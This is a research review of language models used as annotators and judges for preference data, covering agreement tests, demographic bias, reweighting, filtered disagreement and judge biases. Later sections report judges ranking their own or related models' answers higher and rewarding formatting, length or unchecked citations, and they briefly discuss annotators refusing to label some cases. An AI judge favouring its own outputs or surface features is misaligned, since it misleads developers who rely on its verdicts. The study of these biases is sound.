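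A model can also pass on one quality and fail on another within the same dataset. For summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A preference label combines several such qualities in one choice, so a single pass or fail can't show which of them the model judges badly.

### Swapping one human label for the model's

Preference datasets often can't meet the test's requirement that the same people label many of the same items. A large pool of participants may contribute a few judgments each, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that requires several human labels per item, but they can come from anyone. Eleven of the paper's 20 datasets don't meet the requirements of earlier tests.

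One of those earlier tests, by He and colleagues, replaces all of one person's labels with the model's and checks whether alpha stays about the same. The model they tried blended in among people rating films but not among people judging political statements. Their test looks for equivalence, so a model that raised agreement too much would fail as well. Omar and colleagues test only whether agreement falls. AltRA-Test works as follows:

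1. Draw items at random from the human-labeled set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three, chosen at random, with the model's label.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha across all items for the human panels, $R_h$, and for the mixed panels, $R_m$.
4. Compute the margin, $\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - R_h)$, and the adjusted gap, $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$.
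5. Repeat the process 300 times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the adjusted gaps is above zero.

The null hypothesis is $R_m + \varepsilon \le R_h$, meaning that swapping in the model lowers agreement by at least the margin $\varepsilon$. A model passes only if there is enough evidence to reject this hypothesis, so a good model can fail when there are too few items.

The margin lets disagreement grow by up to a tenth, so the mixed panels' alpha may be 0.01 lower than people's when people's alpha is 0.9, and 0.072 lower when it is 0.28. The model's own agreement with people can fall further than this, because the model is involved in only two of the three pairings in each mixed panel. When the model uses each label as often as people do, the mixed alpha is one third of the alpha between people plus two thirds of the alpha between the model and people. With a human alpha of 0.28,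 the mixed alpha can fall to 0.208, which corresponds to an alpha of only 0.17 between the model and a person.

Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 using simulations with known correct labels. With 200 items and four possible labels, models less noisy than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and noisier models passed about 1% of the time. With only two possible labels, the pass rate for the less noisy models dropped to 82%, so a plain A-or-B preference task needs more items than most tasks.

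### Which models passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Because not every model can process every kind of input, there were 201 pairings of a model with a dataset. With the default prompt, which has the model reason before it answers, models passed in 71 pairings, or 35%. Counting each model's result with its best prompting technique on each dataset raised the number to 95, or 47%.

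The second figure somewhat overstates how well the model would do in practice, because a model that gets up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck, and a developer would have to know in advance which technique to use. The best single technique, a majority vote over the model's answers to three kinds of prompt, produced 83 passes.

Whether a model passed depended heavily on the dataset. Every model passed when inferring the star rating of a restaurant review, but none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments, the severity of hate speech or the intensity of loneliness. Human agreement doesn't explain these differences, since alpha was 0.31 for persuasiveness and 0.90 for loneliness. Stronger models did better overall. With its best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while the two GPT-5.6 models passed on eight and nine of 17.

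In 49 of the 71 default passes, the mixed panels agreed more than the human panels did. In those cases the model was closer to the group's shared judgment than a randomly chosen member was. Researchers can check whether the model was also more accurate only where correct answers exist, and one image dataset has them. On that dataset, people were right 94% of the time on average. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the other 36 did.

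That strongly supports the test on a task with clear answers and a human alpha of 0.88. On other tasks, the verdict depends partly on which test is used. On nine datasets where the Alternative Annotator Test also works, the two tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. On an irony dataset, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On a conversation-safety dataset, four models passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. Nobody can say which verdicts were right without correct answers to compare them with.

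### Preference labels, where people barely agree

MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair, is the only one of the 20 datasets that contains preferences between chat responses. Human alpha was 0.28 on a five-point scale of preference strength. With the default prompt, the mixed panels' alpha ranged from 0.12 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.24 with each of the two GPT-5.6 models, which is below the human alpha by less than the margin of 0.072. With three small models, it was 0.19 or less, which is below the permitted level.

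By the calculation above, an alpha of 0.33 for the mixed panels implies about 0.36 between Gemini and a person, if Gemini uses the five labels as often as people do. That is higher than the 0.28 between two people, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement. The figure doesn't show whether Gemini differs from people at random or consistently favours the same kind of response.

Most of the other preference datasets have even less human agreement. Alpha was 0.12 for two sets of image comparisons, 0.04 for generated videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. The margin is widest when people agree least, so useless annotators can pass. In simulations, a model that labeled at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time below 0.05. People whose alpha is near zero are almost random themselves,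 so replacing one of them loses nothing. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref meets that standard, but the image, video and speech preferences don't.

A model can also pass the test on pooled labels while fitting a minority of annotators poorly, so Omar and colleagues offer a version that runs the test group by group. Neither test changes any labels, and using human labels to correct a model's errors is a separate step.

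Errors that people and the model share go undetected, because the human labels are the standard. A model can therefore increase its agreement by repeating the annotators' mistakes, and a more accurate model can fail the test. Omar and colleagues simulated this by giving each item one tempting wrong label. When both people and models tended to choose it, every model that was less noisy than the people passed. When only the people tended to choose it, the pass rate for the less noisy models fell to 91%.

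## Whose judgments and which cases go missing?

If the labels are meant to represent a whole population's preferences, a model annotator that matches some groups' preferences poorly leaves out part of that population. Individual cases can also go missing, such as when an annotator refuses to judge a prompt or a developer discards pairs on which judges disagree. Human labeling has both problems too, so the question is whether using a model reduces or worsens them.

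### Whose ratings do models reproduce by default?

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 people on three tasks: rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets. The people had reported their gender, age, race and education, so the researchers could compare each model with each group. Eleven of the models were base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve were instruct models, which are further trained to follow instructions and are the kind developers normally use as annotators.

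The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings because two groups can have the same average and still disagree. Four men and four women rated one profane comment about laws on women's bodies, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The men chose 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women chose 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, although the men nearly agreed and the women were split.

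The similarity score depends on how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the group's:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|$$

$P_k$ is the probability the model gives to ratings up to $k$, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's ratings up to $k$. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they sit at opposite ends of the scale. The table compares the four men with Meta's Llama 70B when the prompt named no group.

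| Rating | Men | Model | Men, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.97, so the probability has to move almost one step on average. The score is therefore 1 − 0.97/4, or 0.76. The same model scores 0.64 against the four women.

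When no group was named in the prompt, all the base models and most of the instruct models were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. On average, base models were 0.089 closer to White annotators than to Black annotators, and instruct models were 0.047 closer. These gaps are equivalent to moving 36% and 19% of the probability by one step on the rating scale. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to college-educated annotators, but on offensiveness alone, nine of the twelve instruct models were closest to people with a high school education or less. Gender made almost no difference.

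The direction of the racial gaps is more reliable than their size. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, and a single rating is harder for a model to match. Suppose a group is evenly split between 2 and 3, and a model gives each rating 50%. The model scores 1 against two annotators who chose 2 and 3, but 0.875 against one annotator who chose 2, although it describes the group just as well. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, and a few reversed in base models. Every instruct model still scored higher against White annotators than against the other groups.

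Legal judgments show a similar pattern. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering. They compared the answers with a survey that asked about half of its 500 respondents for reasonable amounts and the rest for ideal ones. The models' answers were modestly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. In the rating tasks, models' answers weren't closer to men's than to women's, so that difference may depend on the kind of judgment.

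The models' answers also varied much less than people's. For example, most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. When nearly every model gives the same answer, the labels leave out people who would have answered differently, whichever demographic group they belong to.

### Naming a group in the prompt

One possible remedy is to tell the model whose view to take. Occhipinti and colleagues added a line to the prompt that assigned the model a race, gender, age or level of education, or two of these at once. They then measured whether this moved the model's ratings closer to those given by people in that group.

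Naming the annotator's traits helped ten of the eleven base models. Of the twelve instruct models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. The average effect on instruct models was close to zero, but naming White people or men brought the models slightly closer to those annotators, while naming Black people, Asian people or women moved them further away. The largest loss for a single trait was 0.033, for Black annotators. On offensiveness, the loss was 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. The pattern doesn't follow minority status exactly, since naming a graduate degree also hurt and naming a high school education helped.

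The models seem to have exaggerated how offensive each group finds the comments. On the five-point scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but naming them raised the instruct models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet naming women raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

The models' politeness ratings started well below the human ratings, so raising them usually brought them closer, even when the group differed from the average in the other direction. Asian annotators found the emails less polite than the average annotator did, but naming this group in the prompt made the models rate the emails as more polite. A model's score can therefore improve because its general error shrinks, even if it has learned nothing about the group.

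A second version of the prompt, written as an interview, produced slightly larger losses, so the problem isn't limited to one wording. The results come from English rating tasks and models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they may not apply to preference pairs or to the strongest closed models. The researchers also excluded Hispanic or Latino annotators and non-binary annotators because there were too few for a stable distribution.

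### Testing a replacement group by group

Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test checks whether swapping in a model's label lowers agreement, and it can be run on one group of annotators at a time. The researchers ran it on DICES-350, a conversation-safety dataset in which the same 123 people rated every conversation. With its best prompt, each of four models passed the test on the pooled labels: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They then repeated the test in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma passed in every group. Gemini and Terra failed only for the 22 Latinx annotators, and Luna failed for them and for two other groups.

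This is weak evidence that the three models misjudge what Latinx people consider unsafe. The results were just below the passing level, and running 13 tests gives even a good model more chances to fail. The Latinx annotators also agreed with one another more than any other group did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, against 0.20 for the whole pool and 0.14 for White annotators), so a model had to agree with them more closely to pass.

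Simulations show more clearly how pooling can work against a minority. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different correct answers. When one group was much larger, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed the pooled test, even if it made fewer mistakes than the human annotators did. Developers who choose a model by its pooled agreement will therefore tend to choose one that follows the majority.

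### Languages and countries

None of these comparisons breaks its results down by country, and there is little evidence from other languages. TaP's comparison of models with people on Chinese prompts, for example, relied on three PhD students.

Some preference datasets cover more people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 participants from many countries, including samples that match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. But all the participants are English-speaking crowd workers, so someone who speaks only Hindi or Portuguese could not take part. PRISM also can't be used for AltRA-Test, which needs at least three labels per item from every group, because each conversation has only one participant.

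*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, another human preference dataset meant to bring the preferences of a wider range of people into training. Developers could use such datasets to find out whose preferences a model annotator misses, but only among the people the datasets include.

### Can a model estimate a group's view better than an outsider?

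Many human labels come from crowd workers or whoever else is easy to recruit. A developer who can't find annotators from a small group may have to choose between a model's guess about that group and an outsider's. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that the model is often the better choice.

People and models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. The correct answer was the average judgment of people from that group, who had rated the comments themselves. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model had a smaller error than a single person's estimate. Human estimates were especially inaccurate when women predicted men's judgments. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own opinions.

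That last result sounds surprising because each woman knows her own opinion. But one opinion is a poor estimate of a percentage. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, a single woman's yes or no has a mean squared error of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The model does better whenever

$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} < 0.21$$

The average of four women's opinions has a mean squared error of about 0.05, or a typical error of 23 percentage points. A model that matches four women can therefore still be far off. The comparison makes the model look good because small human samples are noisy. A sample of 50 women would have a typical error of only 6 points.

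The advantage also shrinks for smaller groups. On DICES-350, the error of one open GPT model grew as the group became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women, and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People did better than most models at identifying the comments on which men and non-binary people differed. Letting a model reason before it answered could make its estimates worse, because it tended to judge the comment's toxicity itself instead of predicting the group's judgment.

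These results are compatible with those of Occhipinti and colleagues. Amin and colleagues asked the model for a percentage and compared its answers with human guesses. Occhipinti and colleagues asked the model to answer as a member of the group and compared it with the same model when no group was specified. A model could get worse when told to answer as a Black woman and still guess Black women's average view better than a random outsider would. Developers who want a group's view from a model may do better to ask what share of the group would prefer answer A, but neither study tested this on preference pairs.

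### Reweighting the annotators

If some members of an underrepresented group did take part, a developer can give their labels more weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow this method from surveys. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. Each annotator in group $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

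where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the annotators. Suppose the population is half type A and half type B, but six of the nine people who label each tweet are type A. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Only the ratio matters, so the developer can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, then add one copy of every B label to the training data.

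Suppose 40% of type A and 80% of type B consider a tweet offensive, and the population figure is 60%. The nine labels will give 53% on average, and adding the copies brings the expected figure back to 60%. But the copies contain no new opinions, so the twelve labels are only about as precise as eight independent ones with equal weights.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators of these two types. They trained classifiers on balanced, unbalanced and reweighted labels, then compared each predicted probability of offensiveness with the share of real annotators who called the tweet offensive. Unbalanced labels made these probabilities less accurate, and the error grew as the two types differed more. Reweighting removed nearly all of the extra error.

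The classifiers' scores on the yes-or-no question barely differed. In the example above, the tweet counts as offensive by majority at either 53% or 60%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which is much rarer, reweighting did not clearly improve results across the full set of tweets, although it showed signs of helping on the ambiguous ones.

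The simulation is a favourable case because the two types were the only source of systematic disagreement. Weighting by age won't help if people disagree because of their politics. The developer also has to decide which population to match, which *High Quality Training Data for AI Models* (Eckman, 2025) lists as an open question.

Reweighting fails when a group has no labels, because there is nothing to weight and the formula divides by the group's share of the annotators, which is zero. The developer can merge the group with a similar one, but this assumes that both would give the same answers. A single model annotator creates the same problem for every group, because its labels don't come from separate people. Asking the model to play each group in turn would produce labels to weight, but Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest that some of these labels would reflect exaggerated ideas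 about the group.

### When do missing labels bias the data?

Missing cases work like missing survey respondents: they bias an average only if they differ from the cases that remain. If $r$ is the share of cases with a usable label, the error in an average is

$$\text{bias} = (1 - r)(\bar{y}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{y}_{\text{missing}})$$

Suppose an annotator skips 100 of 1,000 pairs. The longer answer wins in 55% of the labeled pairs and would have won in 75% of the skipped ones. The rate across all 1,000 pairs is therefore 57%, so the labeled pairs understate it by 2 percentage points. If the skipped pairs were like the rest, skipping them would cause no bias and would increase the standard error by only about 5%.

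A reward model can tolerate some missing data that would bias an average. For example, LLM-jp-4's developers drop pairs in which one answer is much longer than the other. This changes the mix of pairs but doesn't make the remaining labels less correct. The reward model learns less about large differences in length and has to extrapolate from smaller ones.

Missing labels are a worse problem when the verdict affects which ones go missing. For example, a model annotator might readily mark the milder of two violent stories as better but refuse to answer when its verdict favours the more graphic one. Every remaining label would then favour the milder story, and collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't fix this.

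It is hard to tell from these studies how often model annotators refuse. Occhipinti and colleagues ended each prompt with the beginning of an answer, so that the next token should be a letter from A to E. The instruct models gave those letters at least 99.7% of the probability, even for offensive comments. The models can therefore produce a rating when the prompt sets one up, but they might have refused if they had been free to write a reply. Reading a label from the probabilities of the allowed answers always produces one, even for a case the model would have declined to judge.

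When models answer freely, some of their judgments may be unreadable. Patel and colleagues recorded an answer as missing when they couldn't easily extract a number from it. They also removed extreme answers from both the human and the model data. Because this second step selects answers by their value, it makes people look more alike than they are. That strengthens their finding that models vary less than people, but the same trimming in a training set would remove unusual preferences.

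### Pairs on which people or judges split

Developers often drop pairs on which annotators disagree. Nvidia cut its preference dataset HelpSteer2 from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000 for public release by leaving out those with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels for the full HelpSteer2 dataset and for MultiPref, another preference dataset. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref.

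The researchers then examined why annotators disagreed in a sample of these pairs, allowing more than one reason per pair. Differences in length contributed to 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases. Other common reasons were formatting and prompts with several reasonable interpretations. Mistakes in the answers, which annotators might miss or weigh differently, contributed to 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 14% of the MultiPref cases. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or interpretation, and dropping these pairs removes much of the evidence that people's preferences differ.

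Filtering also exaggerates the preferences that remain. Suppose 70% of people choose answer A over answer B, and a developer keeps a pair only if all three annotators agree. All three choose A with probability 0.7³, or 34%, and all three choose B with probability 0.3³, or 3%, so A wins in 93% of the pairs that remain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B triples from 0.85 to 2.54. The filter makes the labels more accurate if A is correct and the other 30% chose B carelessly, but it removes most of the minority's preferences if they really prefer B.

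The same reasoning applies to several model judges, or to one model that sees the answers in both orders. Dropping a pair when the verdict flips removes cases where the model had no stable preference. It keeps cases where the preference was strong, whether because of quality or a consistent bias towards longer answers.

A model annotator's judgments reveal little about which pairs people would disagree on. Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt that allowed ties and counted how often the model picked a winner.

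| What the human annotators did | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The language-model judge named a winner about as often when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. It also consistently favoured certain kinds of answer. In MultiPref pairs where people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When a prompt was ambiguous, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A developer could reasonably prefer either approach, but labels from this judge would favour one.

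Some forms don't allow ties. Suppose 20% of pairs are true ties and the longer answer wins half of the rest. If the annotator has to choose and always picks the longer answer in a tie, the longer answer wins 60% of all pairs. Dropping the ties would keep the rate at 50%, but the reward model would no longer be trained on pairs where the difference between the answers didn't matter. Averaged probabilities, like those Lee and colleagues used, can record a near-tie as a label close to 0.5, but the same label could equally mean that people are sharply divided.

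Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that keeps the disagreement between annotators by predicting both the average reward for each answer and how much that reward varies between people. On MultiPref, it predicted individual preferences with 66% accuracy, as well as a standard reward model did. It ranked a pair that strongly divided people as more divisive than another pair 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. This is a modest improvement, and the method needs several human labels for each training pair. A single verdict from a model annotator can't replace them because it contains no information about how much people differ.

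### Answers that no one had the chance to choose

A preference can also be missing because none of the candidate answers expresses it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that existing ways of collecting preferences cannot learn certain preferences, and its dataset is designed to address this. If a user wants a two-sentence reply with no caveats, but every candidate is long and full of caveats, the user can only pick the least bad one, and the label will record a preference between answers they didn't want.

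This limits human and model annotators equally, and neither reweighting nor a better judge can fix it. Drawing candidates from many models helps only if their answers differ. TaP collected answers from 65 models but kept five per prompt, while the Olmo 3 pairs built without a judge all come from two models in the same family. A reward model trained on those pairs learns which of the two models' styles to favour, and it has to extrapolate to predict how people would rate an answer unlike either.

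## Which features of a response sway a model annotator?

Two answers can contain the same facts and still differ in length, layout or tone. Readers care about these things too, so a model annotator isn't biased just because it picks the neater answer more often. It is biased if a feature changes the model's choices more than it changes the target's, while the quality of the content stays the same. For two versions of an answer that differ in one feature,

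$$\text{bias} = P_{\text{model}} - P_{\text{target}}$$

where each $P$ is the chance of choosing the version with the feature. Suppose a model picks the version with bullet points 80% of the time. If the target is the preferences of users who pick it 60% of the time, the bias is 20 percentage points. If the target is a written policy that tells annotators to ignore layout, the model should pick each version equally often, and the bias is 30 points.

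Researchers apply this test in two ways. Some edit one feature of a response and see whether the verdict changes, which isolates the effect of that feature if the content stays the same. Others use regression on a large set of existing pairs to estimate the weight of many features at once. Regression covers answers that chat models actually produce, but the weight it gives a feature can include the effect of something unmeasured. For example, longer answers may win because they are more complete.

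### Formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model write the same content twice for each of 50 questions, once as plain prose and once in markdown, the markup chat models use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judge models from 2024 and 2025 compared the versions. For 30 of the pairs, two people, including Soumik, also chose the version they would rather read and use.

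| Annotator | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

Four of the five models chose markdown far more often than the people did. Llama chose it in 73% of pairs, called nearly all the others ties, and chose prose only once. When GPT-4o picked a winner, it chose markdown about as often as the people did.

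Two raters can't represent a population, and these two agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Their 57% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Even if the true figure were 70%, the top of that range, both Gemini models and Claude would exceed it by at least 13 points.

Some of the models' preference for markdown may be sensible. Claude always chose markdown on mathematics questions but had no net preference on creative writing, and headings and lists probably help readers more with mathematics than with creative writing. Thirty pairs spread over five topics are too few to show whether people's preferences follow the same pattern.

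### Length

To test for length bias, Soumik had a model expand short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude. With 50 pairs, the last two scores aren't clearly different from zero.

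A judge could score near zero because it ignores length, even when a longer answer says more. Soumik checked this with 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was the other answer cut off at about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude could apparently tell padding from substance. No people judged the padded pairs. The score assumes that a fair annotator would call them ties, although some readers might find the extra explanation helpful and others tedious.

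Current models also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked one another's answers. An answer twice as long placed 1.31 positions higher out of eight, after adjustment for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. This figure may overstate length bias, because longer medical answers may well be more complete, but it could also understate it if short answers had other advantages.

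### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for up to 12 biases. To test features of style, they took pairs of responses that people had already labelled and used a model to add the feature to the worse response and remove it from the better one. In their examples, a response that wrongly claims 0.11 is greater than 0.9 is edited to include an invented reference to the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" or the word "undoubtedly". The table shows how often a judge that had chosen correctly before the edit chose wrongly after it.

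| Judge | Length | Citations | Formatting | Confident tone | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 35.2% |

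Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes judges less susceptible, because the three models they class as reasoning models (the first three rows) have the lowest overall rates among the judges that write out a verdict. But Kimi K2, which they don't class as a reasoning model, has nearly the same overall rate as o4-mini and is much less sensitive to length. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models with only 8 billion parameters averaged 11.4% on the nine biases that apply to them. The weaker judges in the table are older or smaller, so reasoning may help, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Training a model specifically to judge can make it more susceptible. Prometheus 7B is a small model built for evaluation, and a confident tone overturned 68.4% of its correct choices.

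These rates also include some random error. If the edits only made judges less consistent, they would switch from wrong to right as often as from right to wrong. Across 4,504 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 pairs, or 2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, a net loss of 22%. Claude's systematic error is therefore far smaller than its 10.2% rate.

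On the other hand, the benchmark may miss some biases. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the rewritten pairs and dropped those on which its choice no longer matched the human label. This filter can hide biases that Gemini shares with other judges, because it removes pairs that would reveal them. People labelled only the original pairs, so the results show how far judges depart from the original ranking. Crowd workers might have made some of the same mistakes on the rewritten pairs.

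### Citations, weighed against other features

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used regression to compare people with four open models on the same pairs. The main dataset, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question, both with citations. The model is a version of Bradley-Terry:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \beta_1\Delta_{\text{variety}} + \beta_2\Delta_{\text{count}} + \beta_3\Delta_{\text{age}} + \beta_4\Delta_{\text{length}} + \beta_5\Delta_{\text{content}} + u$$

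$P(A)$ is the chance that the annotator chooses answer A, and each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature. Variety is highest when the citations are spread evenly over many sources, age is how old the cited works are, and content is how much an answer includes that the other doesn't. The term $u$ accounts for differences between the chat models that wrote the answers and between kinds of question, which makes this a mixed-effects model.

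When people judged the answers, an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. Variety had a larger effect on all four models, from 5.2 points for Gemma to 7.5 for Llama. The same increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance by 2.1 points with Llama and 12.8 with Skywork-Critic, a model trained as a judge, but had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen. Length had no significant effect on people's choices, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers.

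Unmeasured quality is less of a problem here than in most regressions because people and models judged the same answers. Human inconsistency could still explain part of the gap, since careless choices shrink every effect in the human data. Both of Skywork's citation effects are nearly four times the human ones, as we would expect if Skywork had the same preferences as people but applied them more consistently. But inconsistency would explain the whole difference only if people had chosen at random about three quarters of the time. This explanation doesn't fit Llama, which gave variety much more weight than people did and the number of citations less.

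Unlike the people, the models could not open the cited sources, so they rewarded a varied list of references without checking whether the references supported the answer.

### Self-preference and real quality

Self-preference is harder to measure than a taste for bullet points because a model that often chooses its own answers may simply write good ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" judgment of an answer's quality from the score that its own model gives it. Where no gold judgment exists, researchers can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues calculate

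$$D = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

Rank 1 is first place, so a positive $D$ means a model ranks its own answer higher than the other models do. The table shows four of the study's eight models. The two columns of ranks follow from the published win rates and values of $D$.

| Model | Rivals beaten in its own ranking | Own rank | Others' rank | $D$ |
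|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The other judges also thought Opus wrote the best answers, so its high win rate alone doesn't show extreme bias. Both Qwen models ranked their own weak answers higher than other judges did, a bias that their win rates make look modest. The size of $D$ also depends on how much room an answer has to rise. An answer that others place second can rise by only one position, so Opus's $D$ of 0.97 is almost the largest value it could have had.

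All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The average position in any ranking of eight is 4.5, but the models gave their own answers an average position of 3.4, so at least some of them must have ranked their own answers too high. The doctors' review of the answers is unfinished, so some models may have been right to rank their own answers higher than the others did.

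The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself. Removing the scoring criteria barely changed the result. It also didn't depend on the judges knowing who wrote each response, since the names were hidden, and showing them on a subset of questions reduced the average from 1.24 to 1.15.

### A preference for familiar text

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar preference for related models. They used larger and smaller versions of four open model families from 2024, and no model judged its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support (the share of comparisons won, with ties counted as half), while the other judges gave them 54%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about 50%, while the other judges gave them 42%. Measured this way, both families gained 7.6 points from their own judge, and the gain across the four families ranged from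 3.4 to 8.4 points. The Yi judge's scores alone don't reveal this bias, because it also gave other families' answers about 50%, whereas the Qwen judge gave other families' answers 46%.

On pairs where two human annotators agreed, controlling for their verdict also left the family effect almost unchanged. A judge assigned each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned to tokens in other families' answers, and adjusting for this difference cut the effect by 61%. The adjustment can't prove that familiarity causes the effect, but it is consistent with the finding that judges favour their own answers even when the names are hidden.

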